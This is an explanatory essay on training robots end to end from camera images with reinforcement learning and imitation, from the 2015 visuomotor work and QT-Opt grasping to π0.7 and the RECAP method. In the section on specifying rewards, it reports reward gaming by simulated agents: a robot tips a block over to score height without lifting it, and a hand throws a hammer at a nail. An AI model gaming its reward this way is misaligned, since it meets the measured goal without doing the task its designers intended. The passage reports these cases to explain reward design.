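# End-to-end reinforcement learning from vision and general-purpose robots: what works now and what a few years of research would change

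## What does it mean for a robot to learn general behaviour end to end from vision?

End-to-end reinforcement learning from vision trains a robot by trial and error, using one neural network to turn camera images into motor commands. The robot attempts a task without being programmed with the steps, a person or a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have trained real robot arms roughly this way since at least 2015. A general-purpose robot would do most kinds of physical work in places it has never been. It is still an open question whether this method, alone or combined with learning from human demonstrations, can produce such a robot, and how soon.

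### From camera to motor and back

Folding a shirt is a good test case because cloth rarely lies the same way twice. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this task on two large industrial arms, controlled by a model of the same name from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. One camera faces the work and another sits on each wrist. The network takes in the images, the current joint angles and a written instruction, and outputs a "chunk" of 50 future commands. Each command is a set of target joint positions, and a simple feedback controller drives the motors towards them. These arms take 20 commands a second, so a chunk covers two and a half seconds. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk computed from newer images.

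The next images show how the last movement changed the cloth, and the model computes its next commands from them. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A laundry robot accidentally pulled two T-shirts out of the bin. When the second got in the way of folding the first, the robot picked it up and threw it back. The company's researchers had not expected this, and found that the robot did it every time. The model used about one second of visual context.

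π0.7 folded the shirt in 80% of attempts on the industrial arms, although all the folding in its training data came from other robots. Ten experienced operators controlled the same arms remotely and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, but they had not folded shirts with these arms before.

### What reinforcement learning maximises, and what imitation does

The trained network is a *policy*, written π(a | o): it gives the probability of each action *a* after an observation *o*. One attempt at the task is an *episode*. In the T-shirt and shorts task of Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, an episode starts with a garment in a basket and succeeds if the robot folds it and stacks it in a corner of the table within 200 seconds. The *reward* is a number attached to each time step, and reinforcement learning (RL) searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

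J(π) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the average over all episodes the policy π would produce, which vary in how the shirt falls.

Amin and colleagues use a simple reward. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure. The robot loses 1 point for every step before the end, then nothing more if it succeeds or a large penalty if it fails. At 50 commands a second, a successful fold that takes 100 seconds scores −5,000, one that takes 150 seconds scores −7,500, and a failure scores far lower than either, so the best policy succeeds quickly. But the reward doesn't show the robot how to hold a sleeve. A 200-second episode has 10,000 commands and only one human judgement, and much of the difficulty of RL is working out which of those commands deserve the credit.

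Imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, avoids that difficulty. A person drives the robot through the task many times, and training then maximises

E_D[ log π(a | o) ]

where D is the set of recorded demonstrations. In words, the policy should assign high probability to whatever the person did. There is no reward. The average also runs over different situations: those the demonstrator got into, whereas J(π) covers the ones the policy gets itself into. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, explained why this matters. A small mistake puts the robot in a state that the training data does not cover, further mistakes become likelier there, and the errors compound.

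Amin and colleagues add that an imitator can at best match its demonstrations. I don't think this prevents it from beating a demonstrator's average, since Ai and colleagues label each training episode with its speed and quality, then request the fast, clean style at test time. Still, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that collecting more demonstrations of the same kind stopped improving performance on three tasks.

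RL can in principle outperform the demonstrator, but it needs some successes to reinforce, and random arm movements almost never fold a shirt. Starting from demonstrations gives RL a policy that already succeeds some of the time.

### One network or a chain of modules

"End to end" describes how the software is organised, whether or not it is trained with RL. An engineer can train an end-to-end network purely by imitation, or use RL for one module of a conventional robot.

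The conventional design splits the job into parts, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls See, Think and Act. In its drone example, an object detector runs about 30 times a second, a 3D map updates twice a second, a planner produces a path 10 times a second, and a flight controller updates 200 times a second to follow that path. Engineers decide in advance what each module passes to the next, such as an object's position or a path to follow.

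Hausman argues that this design breaks down at the hand-offs between modules. The perception module can give the planner a cup's position and orientation in six numbers, but no such short description exists for a crumpled shirt. If the perception module leaves out the edge of the collar, the planner cannot recover it. In an end-to-end network, training determines what information passes from the pixels to the movement.

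In 2015, Levine and colleagues tested whether training vision and control together works better than training them separately. On tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle, joint training produced more consistent policies that also coped better with variation. Their network had 92,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with about five billion in π0.7.

Pipelines are still useful because engineers can test each module alone and often tell which part failed. Gammelli and colleagues treat the two designs as ends of a spectrum, and argue that a robot still has to see, think and act in some form even where no visible boundary separates the three. Real systems are often mixtures. The 2015 network set the motor torques directly, while π0.7 leaves that to a hand-written controller. π0.7 also folded shirts better on the industrial arms when a second learned network generated pictures of how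 the scene should look a few seconds later. Such a system is no longer strictly one network, but it still counts as end to end in the loose sense now common in the field, because people hand-built no perception or planning stage between the cameras and the joint targets.

### Vision-language-action models

π0.7 is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Its starting point is a vision-language model, the kind of AI system that takes in pictures and text and answers in text. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) draws the line at the output: a vision-language model produces text, plans or programs that some other component must carry out, whereas a VLA outputs the robot's actions itself.

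Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term "vision-language-action model" to Google's RT-2, which encoded robot actions as text so that a language model could output them like words. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates RT-2 to July 2023 and compares its role in robotics to GPT-3's in language. The approach is attractive because the robot can use what the model learned from the web, such as which part of a picture the word "sleeve" refers to. Hausman argues that a robot trained only on its own experience would have to learn every such connection first-hand.

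Many newer VLAs no longer write their actions as text. π0.7 attaches a smaller network, the "action expert", to the vision-language model and generates movement by *flow matching*. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into a chunk of 50 commands. People fold shirts in different ways, and a network that averaged them might aim halfway between the left sleeve and the right one and grip neither. Starting from random numbers lets the network produce one of those ways instead of the average.

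Training comes in stages. *Pretraining* gives the model broad abilities. π∗0.6 was pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot, together with images and text from the web. *Fine-tuning* then adapts the model to a narrower job. According to Kadam and Parsa, the default is more imitation, using demonstrations from the target robot. Amin and colleagues followed that step with RL, in which the robot practised the job and people occasionally stepped in to correct it. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a commercial service in which customers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the company's pretrained model on it. The amount of fine-tuning a robot needs is changing, though. π0.7 folds laundry and makes espresso without any fine-tuning for those particular tasks.

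### Three claims that need separate evidence

Optimism about robot learning tends to bundle together three different claims.

The boldest claim is that RL is enough by itself, starting from nothing. David Silver, known for his work on RL, has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, his investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" meant to discover everything, including motor skills, from its own experience: "No pre-training. No imitation." Silver has long argued that only RL can take AI beyond human knowledge (Fortune, 2026). The investors' announcement states the ambition of a research programme and should not count as a result in robotics.

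A more modest claim is that robots should start by learning from imitation and complete their training with RL. Tobi Springenberg, Hausman's colleague, defends this view in the Sequoia Capital interview. He thinks it is unrealistic to make robots dependable by collecting ever more human demonstrations, and expects robots to gather a growing share of their data by working on their own.

Levine believes that general-purpose robots are near, but his argument does not depend on RL. He told Patel that he would ideally like deployed robots to improve through RL, but that a mixture of autonomous work and human guidance could also achieve this.

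Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, the main result of Amin and colleagues is that practice more than doubled the rate of successful completions on some of their hardest tasks. This is good evidence that RL is valuable after imitation, but it doesn't support RL from scratch, because the practice began from a model already trained on a huge stock of demonstrations. It also does little to show that general robots are near. When an interviewer asked whether learning to press coffee grounds more gently also made the robot better at folding boxes, Springenberg said that in this case it did not.

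The shirt result for π0.7 bears more directly on generality, because a skill transferred to robot arms that had never practised it. But the model's training data included both human demonstrations and episodes recorded by RL-trained models, so the 80% can't show which method was responsible. One of the claims could also prove true and the other false. RL alone might be sufficient but take thirty years, or imitation on enough data might produce general robots soon, with RL adding only minor improvements.

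### How general is general?

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call the testing of generalization "the Wild West of modern robotics", because each research group picks its own tests. Five measures make the results easier to compare:

- Range of tasks: how many different jobs one policy can do. A robot that folds eleven kinds of garment has a wider range than one that folds T-shirts, and still does only laundry.
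- Novelty of places and objects: how far the test departs from the training data. Gao and colleagues distinguish changes in what the cameras show, in the wording of the instruction, and in the movement required. New lighting over the same shirt is a much milder test than a garment that needs a different fold.
- Reliability: how often the robot succeeds, and whether it keeps succeeding over many hours.
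- Length of task: how long the robot must pursue a single goal. Amin and colleagues ran their robot for 13 hours making espresso, which is impressive as reliability. Each drink was still a task with a limit of 200 seconds.
- Freedom from human help: how much people contribute by remote control, rescue or advice. π0.7 loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task missing from its robot data, while a person talked it through the steps. A policy trained on those spoken instructions later did about as well without the coach.

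Some schemes combine such measures into one scale. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models for robots, grades robots by levels at which autonomy, task difficulty and adaptability all rise together. Actual robots do not improve so evenly. Levine told Patel that going from 10 tasks to 100 mostly requires collecting more of the same data, while robustness, speed and the handling of unusual cases need other kinds of scaling, which his company was still trying to identify. Improving on one measure can also mean doing worse on another. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, but 60–80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They add that it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new because the dataset is so large and varied.

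Levine's goal is at the far end of all five. He imagines an owner telling a household robot once that dinner is at six, that laundry is on Saturdays, and that it should ask every Monday what to buy. The robot then runs the home for six months or a year. In 2025, Levine guessed that this level was about five years away.

Doing a household's chores for six months takes far more reliability than folding one shirt. Suppose the household needs 20 chores a day, or about 3,600 in six months. A robot that succeeds at 90% of them fails 360 times. At 99% it fails 36 times, and at 99.9% three or four times. Whether the owner could accept that many failures depends on whether the robot notices and corrects them, and on how serious they are, since a pan left on a lit stove is more urgent than a dropped sock.

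## Why did early reinforcement learning from camera images not produce general robots?

Between 2015 and 2021, researchers used reinforcement learning to teach real robots to screw caps onto bottles, pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin and turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with one hand. Some of the success rates would still be good today. But in each project, people had first removed much of the difficulty by hand. They gave the robot the objects' positions, wrote a crude version of the skill for it to start from, or built a workspace that mostly reset itself. A general robot would need someone to repeat this work for every new job, and nobody had an easy way to do that.

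Alex Irpan, then working on robotics at Google Brain, described many of the difficulties in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). He wrote that when people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. Four months later, he and his colleagues published one of the best real-robot RL results of the period. This is consistent with his essay, which also listed conditions that make RL easier, including experience that is easy to generate in large amounts, a simplified problem, and a clear reward that the robot cannot game. The robot projects that succeeded had arranged for most of these conditions.

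### Knowing where the bottle is

Levine and colleagues' 2015 system ran on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. A single network used a camera image and the arm's joint readings to set the torques of the arm's seven joints. The network had 92,000 parameters, while trial-and-error methods of the time generally worked poorly with more than about 100.

Guided policy search got round this by splitting the learning in two. RL first produced several simple controllers, one for each starting position of the target object. Each controller was only a formula that turned exact positions and speeds into torques, so 20 to 25 attempts could be enough to learn one. The large network then learned to imitate these controllers through ordinary supervised training, producing the same torques from the camera image. Training alternated between the two steps and pushed each controller towards behaviour that the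 network could reproduce.

| Task | Practice trials | End to end | Vision trained first, then fixed | End to end, with visual distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger onto a rack | 156 | 100% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Block into a shape-sorting cube | 171 | 96.3% | 70.4% | 87.5% |
| Toy hammer claw under a nail | 240 | 91.1% | 62.2% | 78.3% |
| Cap onto a bottle | 288 | 88.9% | 55.6% | 62.5% |

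The third and fourth columns show results for target positions used in training, with 18 to 45 test attempts per task, so a gap of a few points between them could be due to chance. The gap is much larger on the three harder tasks. Many of the tasks allow only a few millimetres of error, but a vision network trained separately to locate the object was off by about a centimetre.

Each practice trial lasted five seconds, and the robot spent only about 15 minutes moving per task. So little practice was enough because the controllers were given the target object's position, which was the hardest thing to work out from the images. During training, the robot usually held the target, such as a bottle, in its left gripper, so the joint angles of the left arm gave its position. The training score also depended on this position, since it measured the distance between points on the right hand and points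 on the target. At test time, the network had to locate the target using only the camera.

Early training methods needed the object's position, which was available when the robot held the object, such as a bottle, in its other hand. Levine and colleagues pointed out that objects free to move would require something like a motion capture system during training. The trained policies also did badly when the backdrop changed drastically or clutter touched the object. Models like π0.7 have since made this approach obsolete for general use, because they learn from demonstrations recorded with ordinary cameras and don't need measured object positions.

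### Exploration: waiting for the first success

If nobody can measure the distance to the goal, the simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A robot that starts with random movements may take a very long time to succeed even once.

Suppose a task needs ten correct choices, and a robot acting by chance makes each one correctly with probability 1/4. It completes the task with probability

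(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about once in a million attempts. At 30 seconds an attempt, a robot that never stops makes 2,880 attempts a day and waits about a year for its first success. In the meantime every attempt scores zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. An attempt with nine correct choices looks exactly as bad as one with none.

If the robot instead starts with a policy that gets each choice right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). The expected wait for a success falls from a year to about a minute and a half, and the robot gets about 1,000 successes to learn from on the first day. Even at 50% per choice, it succeeds about three times a day. Real choices aren't independent, and a robot can sometimes recover from a wrong one, but the multiplication shows why pretraining helps so much.

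Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) met this problem at Google with grasping, which is a short task. In *QT-Opt*, they placed seven robot arms in front of bins of assorted objects. Each arm had a two-finger gripper and one camera looking over its shoulder, and earned a reward of 1 if it ended the episode holding an object above a certain height. Random movements earned that reward too rarely for the robots to learn, so the researchers wrote a short script that chose a random spot, lowered the open gripper, closed it and lifted. The script worked 15–30% of the time, which was enough for learning to start. Once the learned policy succeeded 50% of the time, it took over collecting data, with a random action mixed in one time in five.

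Successes alone were not enough, however. In a simulated version of the task, a policy trained on 300,000 recorded steps from the script succeeded 20% of the time. Training on the same number of steps from a half-trained policy gave 37%, and an even mix of the two gave 86%. The script nearly always moved down and then up, so its data contained little about what happens when a robot does something else, while the half-trained policy made more varied mistakes.

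A programmer can write a grasping script in an afternoon, but a script that folds a shirt even 15% of the time is much harder to write. A household robot would need a similar script for each chore. Human demonstrations later supplied the successful attempts that these scripts were meant to provide, since every good demonstration completes the task.

### The number of attempts

The robots in the grasping project made about 580,000 attempts over four months, in around 800 robot-hours. A policy trained on this stored data alone picked up 87% of test objects. The researchers then let the robots practise with the newest version of the policy while it was still training. After 28,000 more grasps, the success rate was 96% over 714 attempts on objects not used in training, although the robots, bins and camera positions were the same as in training.

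This was a success for RL. An earlier grasping system, which chose each movement for its chance of an immediate grasp, scored 78% after 900,000 grasps. The new policy was better at preparing a grasp and at recovering from a bad one. It knocked over a ketchup bottle that was awkward to hold upright, and in another test it broke up a block puzzle too wide for the gripper. When experimenters pushed a tennis ball out from between the fingers, the new policy still got hold of it in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the earlier system. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. Practice is most informative when the robot sees the consequences of its current mistakes. The final 28,000 grasps raised the score by nine points with less than a twentieth of the original amount of data.

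But this was only one skill, and at four months each, a hundred skills would take a laboratory with seven robots about 33 years. Part of those four months went on research, so a company repeating the process could go faster, though the total time would still grow with each new skill. Irpan had made a similar complaint about video games, where one of the best algorithms of 2017 needed about 83 hours of play to reach a typical human score on Atari games that most people pick up within minutes. He attributed this to the algorithm's generality, since an algorithm that assumes nothing about the problem must learn from data what an engineer could have built in. The robot time needed for a new skill has fallen greatly since 2018, mostly because training now starts from a pretrained model.

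To avoid the need for training time on physical robots, OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). Over several months, the simulated hands accumulated about 13,000 years of experience, using 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, while the hand had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube.

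A simulator never matches a real hand exactly, so the training varied the simulation. It began with a single setting based on measurements of the real robot. An automatic procedure then pushed one property at a time, such as friction or the weight of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there. The range grew if the policy did well and shrank if it did badly. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with a true value of about 9.8. The policy had a memory and learned to infer the properties of the hand and cube during an attempt. In simulation, its later flips of the cube took about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than its first.

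The physical test used one fixed scramble, equivalent to one of the hardest possible cubes, that required 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed the full sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. Both full completions relied on a cube with electronic sensors that reported each face's angle. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway in 2 trials and never finished. A 20% success rate over 43 steps corresponds to about 96% per step, so the hand failed most trials despite being quite good at each movement.

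This was also not end-to-end learning in the sense of the 2015 work. One network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, a motion capture system tracked the fingertips, and a separately trained policy chose the finger movements. Akkaya and colleagues suggested that training vision and control together might be one way to handle an unmodified cube. Their method of training in varied simulations has held up better than the hand itself and is still common in robotics. The 13,000 years of practice involved no objects other than a cube, though related experiments used a simple block.

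### Credit assignment

To work out which movements deserve the credit for a success, QT-Opt, the algorithm behind the grasping robots, uses a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward the robot can still expect if it makes movement *a* after seeing *s*. Training nudges each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is what the robot sees next, and the maximum is over its possible next movements. The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes distant rewards count for less.

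With γ = 0.9, which Kalashnikov and colleagues used in some tests, and without the small penalty they later added for each step, the final step of a successful grasp gets a value of 1. The step before it gets 0.9 because it led to a situation with a value of 1, and the one before that gets 0.81. Credit spreads backwards in this way to the early movement towards the object. To act, the robot scores 64 candidate movements with Q, draws another 64 that resemble the best six, and chooses from those.

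A grasping episode had at most 20 steps, so the reward came soon after the actions that earned it. Over the 10,000 commands of a shirt-folding attempt, even γ = 0.999 would shrink the final reward to less than 1/20,000 of its value at the first command, and any errors in the estimates could build up over thousands of steps. Most early projects kept the gap between action and reward short. The 2015 trials lasted five seconds, and Akkaya and colleagues rewarded the hand for every turn and flip, so it never had to learn only from a reward for solving the whole cube. Newer methods can instead reduce the number of choices. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats a whole chunk of commands as one choice.

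Training can also be erratic because the values are estimated from other estimates, using data that the policy itself collects. Irpan ran the same algorithm ten times on a simple simulated pendulum, changing only the random numbers. Three runs failed, but by the field's standards the algorithm still counted as working. He suspected that a policy that happens to make a good attempt early improves quickly and then collects better data, while an unlucky one increasingly predicts that no action will work. Researchers can easily repeat a simulated experiment ten times, but ten four-month runs on seven real robots would take more than three years.

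### Specifying and measuring the reward

A reward for partial progress makes the first success easier to find, but it can teach the wrong behavior. Irpan describes a simulated robot whose task was to stack a red block on a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and in some runs it learned to tip the block over, which raises that face without any lifting. He had also heard of a simulated hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail. At first it punched the nail with its fingers. After the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, it picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

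Rewarding only the final outcome closes most of these loopholes, but it brings back the long wait for a first success. Much of the engineering in the early projects went into managing this trade-off.

Even when the goal is clear, someone or something has to check whether the robot reached it. This is easy in a simulator, because the program has every object's position. After each attempt, the grasping robot moved its arm out of view and the camera took a picture. The robot then released anything it was holding above the bin, and the camera took another. If the two pictures differed enough, the robot must have been holding something. The test missed some small objects, so three of the 28 failures recorded in the final evaluation were really successes, but RL still worked with that level of error.

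Comparing pictures isn't enough to determine whether a carrot is in the correct section of a plate. For such tasks, *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) trained another network to classify the last image of each episode as a success or failure. Users provided examples of the finished state and near misses, such as an object lying next to the plate. The network made mistakes in situations that its training images didn't cover, so people labelled more images, bringing the total to about 5,000 per task. That is manageable for a dozen tasks, but the thousands of things people do in a home would require millions of labels. Many chores also have results that a single picture can't show, such as whether a cup of coffee is hot.

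Today's projects often rely on human judgement. Xu and colleagues have a supervisor mark each episode as a success or failure, much as Amin and colleagues do in their laundry work. This removes most of the set-up work, but the robot cannot practise for long without someone there.

### Resetting the scene, wear and safety

Practice also requires putting things back between attempts. A bin makes this easy because a robot that has picked up a toy can drop it and try again. The grasping robots ran unattended at night and at weekends, and during working hours people swapped the objects every four hours. It would be much harder to leave a robot practising with eggs, or with a coffee machine that needs cleaning after each mistake.

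The 2021 team partly solved the problem by chaining tasks together so that one episode could end where the next began. For example, lifting an object set up the task of placing it on a plate. A robot can practise many household tasks this way, such as opening and closing a drawer, but others, such as cutting bread, cannot be reversed.

Hardware also imposes limits. Akkaya and colleagues had to strengthen their robot hand repeatedly. New tensioners made the finger tendons last five to ten times longer between failures, and a larger pulley at the wrist more than tripled the life of the tendons there. They also set each motor's maximum force by hand, as low as the task allowed, because their automatic methods were worse at preventing breakages. A policy from an earlier project had averaged about 19 successful rotations of a block before failing, but it completed only 4 when they ran it again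 on the modified hand. They attributed the drop to changes in the hardware and the simulation since the first test.

Safety limits can restrict what a robot can learn. In the grasping project, a fixed boundary kept the arms from hitting the sides of the bin. Small objects sometimes rolled into corners outside that boundary, where no policy could have picked them up. When one robot had to empty a bin of 28 objects, its success rate was 88% over the first 20 attempts but 76% over all 30, partly because the last few objects were often small ones stuck in corners. A household robot that practises near people, glassware and hot pans would presumably need much tighter limits than an arm in a fenced cell.

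### From one task to twelve

If each skill takes a lot of data to learn, the obvious remedy is to share data between skills. The 2021 project by Levine, Hausman and others tried this. Seven robots collected data for 12 tasks, which shared one network. The tasks were lifting any object, lifting seven particular kinds of plastic food or container, and placing objects on a divided plate in four ways.

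The central idea was to use each episode for several tasks. Suppose a robot told to lift anything picks up a sausage. The episode is a success for "lift anything" and "lift the sausage", and a failure for "lift the carrot". The robots had collected only 800 successes while trying to lift the sausage, but the general lifting task supplied another 11,200, along with about 740,000 attempts in which they had failed to lift it. A network trained only for this task, on the 12,000 successes and a few thousand failures, succeeded 3% of the time. The shared network, trained on the same successes and the much larger set of failures, succeeded 39% of the time.

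Training on more tasks also improved performance on the simple ones. With the same recorded data, a network trained for two tasks placed objects on the plate 63% of the time, and one trained for all 12 did so 85% of the time. Kalashnikov and colleagues also added two tasks involving cloth. After less than a day of data collection, the previously trained network lifted the cloth in 70% of attempts and covered an object with it in 44%, while a network trained only on the new data succeeded in 33% and 5%. With further practice, the previously trained network reached 92% and 79%.

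This is good evidence that RL can accumulate skills across tasks. The shared network lifted *some* object in 89% of attempts, but its success rate averaged 58% over the 12 tasks and was 29% on the worst. Sharing every episode with every task, the simplest approach, cut the average to 35%, so people had to decide which tasks were alike. The network also couldn't take instructions in language. It received each task as a code for one item on a fixed list, so a user who wanted a new task had to add an item, label images for it and collect more data. All of this took place among bins of plastic food, in scenes far less varied than a single kitchen.

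### Why OpenAI stopped, and the turn to imitation

Some researchers thought the field was making progress on the main problems. About two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had addressed most of them. These algorithms included methods that use data more efficiently and methods that learn from human preferences when there is no reward function.

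OpenAI nevertheless closed its robotics programme, in October 2020 according to the newsletter item *Bye Bye Bots*. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had worked on the cube hand, revealed the decision in 2021 on the Weights & Biases podcast episode *What could make AI conscious?*. His main reason was a lack of data. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes him as saying that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had access to data, and that a shortage of it was holding robotics back. *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) reports that the team had begun in the belief that "we could go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning". Zaremba still believed in the approach for robotics, but felt that it lacked some components needed for artificial general intelligence.

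The team ran short of data despite having 13,000 years of simulated experience, because almost all of that experience involved one hand and one cube. A robot could not learn from it what a dishwasher is. Internet text contains few motor commands, but it covers nearly everything people do. OpenAI's decision was therefore a judgement about where progress would come fastest, and it is weaker evidence about whether robots can learn by RL at all.

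Google's researchers kept working on robots but switched to imitation learning. RT-1, presented in December 2022 by a team that included several of the same people, learned from about 130,000 demonstrations that operators had recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. The demonstrations covered more than 700 written instructions, with fewer than 200 per instruction on average, yet RT-1 succeeded in 97% of tests on instructions from its training set. The rarer tasks in the 2021 project had about 6,000 episodes each and an average success rate of 50%. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Demonstrations also take a person's time, while robots can practice grasping unattended. Still, the comparison shows how much a robot can learn from seeing a task done correctly.

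RT-2 then added knowledge of words and pictures, which had also been missing, by using a vision-language model trained on web data. According to Xu and colleagues, imitation from large sets of demonstrations has since become the dominant way to train general-purpose robot policies. They credit two technical changes in particular: predicting a sequence of actions at once, and using networks that can represent several ways of doing a task.

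Imitation avoids several of the obstacles, since the demonstrator finds the first success and there is no reward to define or credit to assign. Xu and colleagues consider its dependence on demonstrations a particular problem for precise work, where good demonstrations are hard to collect. In 2018, Irpan listed a way of combining imitation with RL among his plausible futures. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had started with supervised learning and then improved through RL, and he thought this was a good approach because a faster method could supply a reasonable starting point. Both Xu and colleagues and Amin and colleagues now train robots in roughly this order.

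## Can a large pretrained robot model improve by practising its job?

A large pretrained robot model can improve with practice, at least at the job it practises. Since late 2025, several companies have taken models that had learned a task from demonstrations, let them repeat the task on real robots, and trained them on the results. Failures usually fell by half or more, and the robots often became faster too. Because the models could already do the task some of the time, they needed only hours or days of practice, compared with four months for the 2018 grasping project. It is less clear how much practising one job improves a robot at others, and how close practice can bring it to perfect performance.

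### Why copying people is not enough

Amin and colleagues say that getting a robot to succeed half of the time by imitation isn't hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. They blame compounding errors, the problem that Levine and colleagues described in 2015. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is less affected, because its small mistakes don't change the situation it faces next.

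One remedy is for a person to watch the robot and take over when it goes wrong. Such an *intervention* demonstrates what to do in the kind of situation the robot gets itself into. But the person has to notice the mistake in time, and the method does little to make the robot faster. Amin and colleagues found it hard to provide any corrections as their T-shirt-folding robot approached the pace of an expert operator.

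A robot trained by imitation also works at the pace of its demonstrations. Engineers can play its movements back faster, but *KinetIQ Ascend*, Humanoid's account of training robots for factories and warehouses, explains why this soon stops working. A gripper can close only so fast, so at high speed the arm starts to pull away before the fingers have closed. Faster playback also doesn't make objects fall, slide or settle any faster.

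Imitation can also teach the wrong cue, a problem researchers call causal confusion. The operator remembers what happened a minute ago and may see the scene from a different angle, while the model has only its own sensors. If the operator waits for a coffee grinder to go quiet, a model without a microphone might learn to move when the heap of coffee reaches a certain height, and then fail when someone changes the amount. This rule works in every demonstration, so nothing in the data shows that it is wrong. During practice it eventually causes failures, and RL can then suppress it.

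### RECAP: labelling good and bad actions

The robot's own attempts provide plenty of data, but a model that copied all of them would also copy the mistakes. Amin and colleagues therefore estimate which actions helped and give the model these estimates, a method they call RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). It uses the reward from their laundry work: −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty for a failure.

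A second, smaller network, called the *value function*, takes the camera images and the instruction and estimates the reward still to come. A value of −3,000 means that the robot probably needs another 3,000 steps, or a minute at 50 commands a second. To train the network, a program goes through each recorded episode and adds up the reward that followed each moment. It rescales the totals to run from −1 to 0, so that long and short tasks are comparable, and sorts them into 201 bins. The network learns to give the correct bin a high probability, and the value is the average of all the bins, weighted by their probabilities. The grasping robots of 2018 learned their estimates partly from other estimates. Amin and colleagues accept that this can work better in principle, but found their own approach simple and highly reliable.

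The *advantage* of an action is how much better things went than the value function expected. During practice, RECAP measures it over the next 50 steps:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+49}) + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t)

Here V(o_t) is the value of what the robot sees at step t. If the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 60 seconds, V is −3,000. One second later the robot has lost 50 points. If the prediction is now 57 seconds (−2,850), the advantage is −50 − 2,850 + 3,000 = +100, so the movement saved two seconds. If the robot has crumpled a sleeve and the prediction is now 70 seconds (−3,500), the advantage is −550.

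A good value function deals with much of the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which action caused a later result. A robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket for the coffee, at a bad angle may struggle much later, when it tries to insert it. The value function's estimate drops at the moment of the bad grasp, which identifies the grasp as the mistake.

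RECAP then labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data was positive. For T-shirts and shorts they set it so that only about 10% was positive, because the starting policy was reliable but slow. Human corrections are always labelled positive, which assumes that the operator's corrections are good actions.

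The model receives the label as ordinary text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before the actions. It trains on all the data, including failures, and learns what both kinds of action look like. When the robot is deployed, its input always contains "Advantage: positive".

For example, suppose the robot has handled a certain tangle of cloth 100 times, pulling the collar 80 times and the sleeve 20 times. Sixteen of the collar pulls and 14 of the sleeve pulls were labelled positive. A model that copied every pull would pull the sleeve 20% of the time. A model asked for positive actions copies only the 30 pulls labelled positive, so it pulls the sleeve 14 times in 30, or 47%. The next round of practice starts from this better policy and can shift it further.

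In general, the improved policy is

π̂(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · [ π(a | positive, o) / π(a | o) ]^β

where the fraction is large for actions that are more common among the good examples than in the data as a whole. With β = 1 the formula reduces to π(a | positive, o), which is exactly what the model produces when its input contains the positive label. Setting β to 2 would raise the sleeve's share to about 75%. High values can push the robot into extreme, aggressive movements, so Amin and colleagues relied mainly on the threshold instead. The formula also shows a limitation: it changes how often the robot chooses between actions it already takes, and cannot suggest one with zero probability. For new solutions, RECAP depends on random variation in the policy and on people's corrections.

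### Avoiding the probability of a movement

Many RL algorithms improve a policy by directly raising the probability of good actions, so they have to calculate that probability. This is easy for a model that writes its actions as text, because it outputs a probability for each symbol. A flow-matching model starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. Calculating the probability of that movement requires working out how the steps stretch and squeeze the space of possible starting numbers, which is too slow to do throughout training.

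RECAP doesn't need the number. As in imitation learning, it trains the policy to reproduce the recorded movement from the images and the instruction, but it also gives the policy the label as an input. This training method also lets RECAP use old data from people and from earlier versions of the policy.

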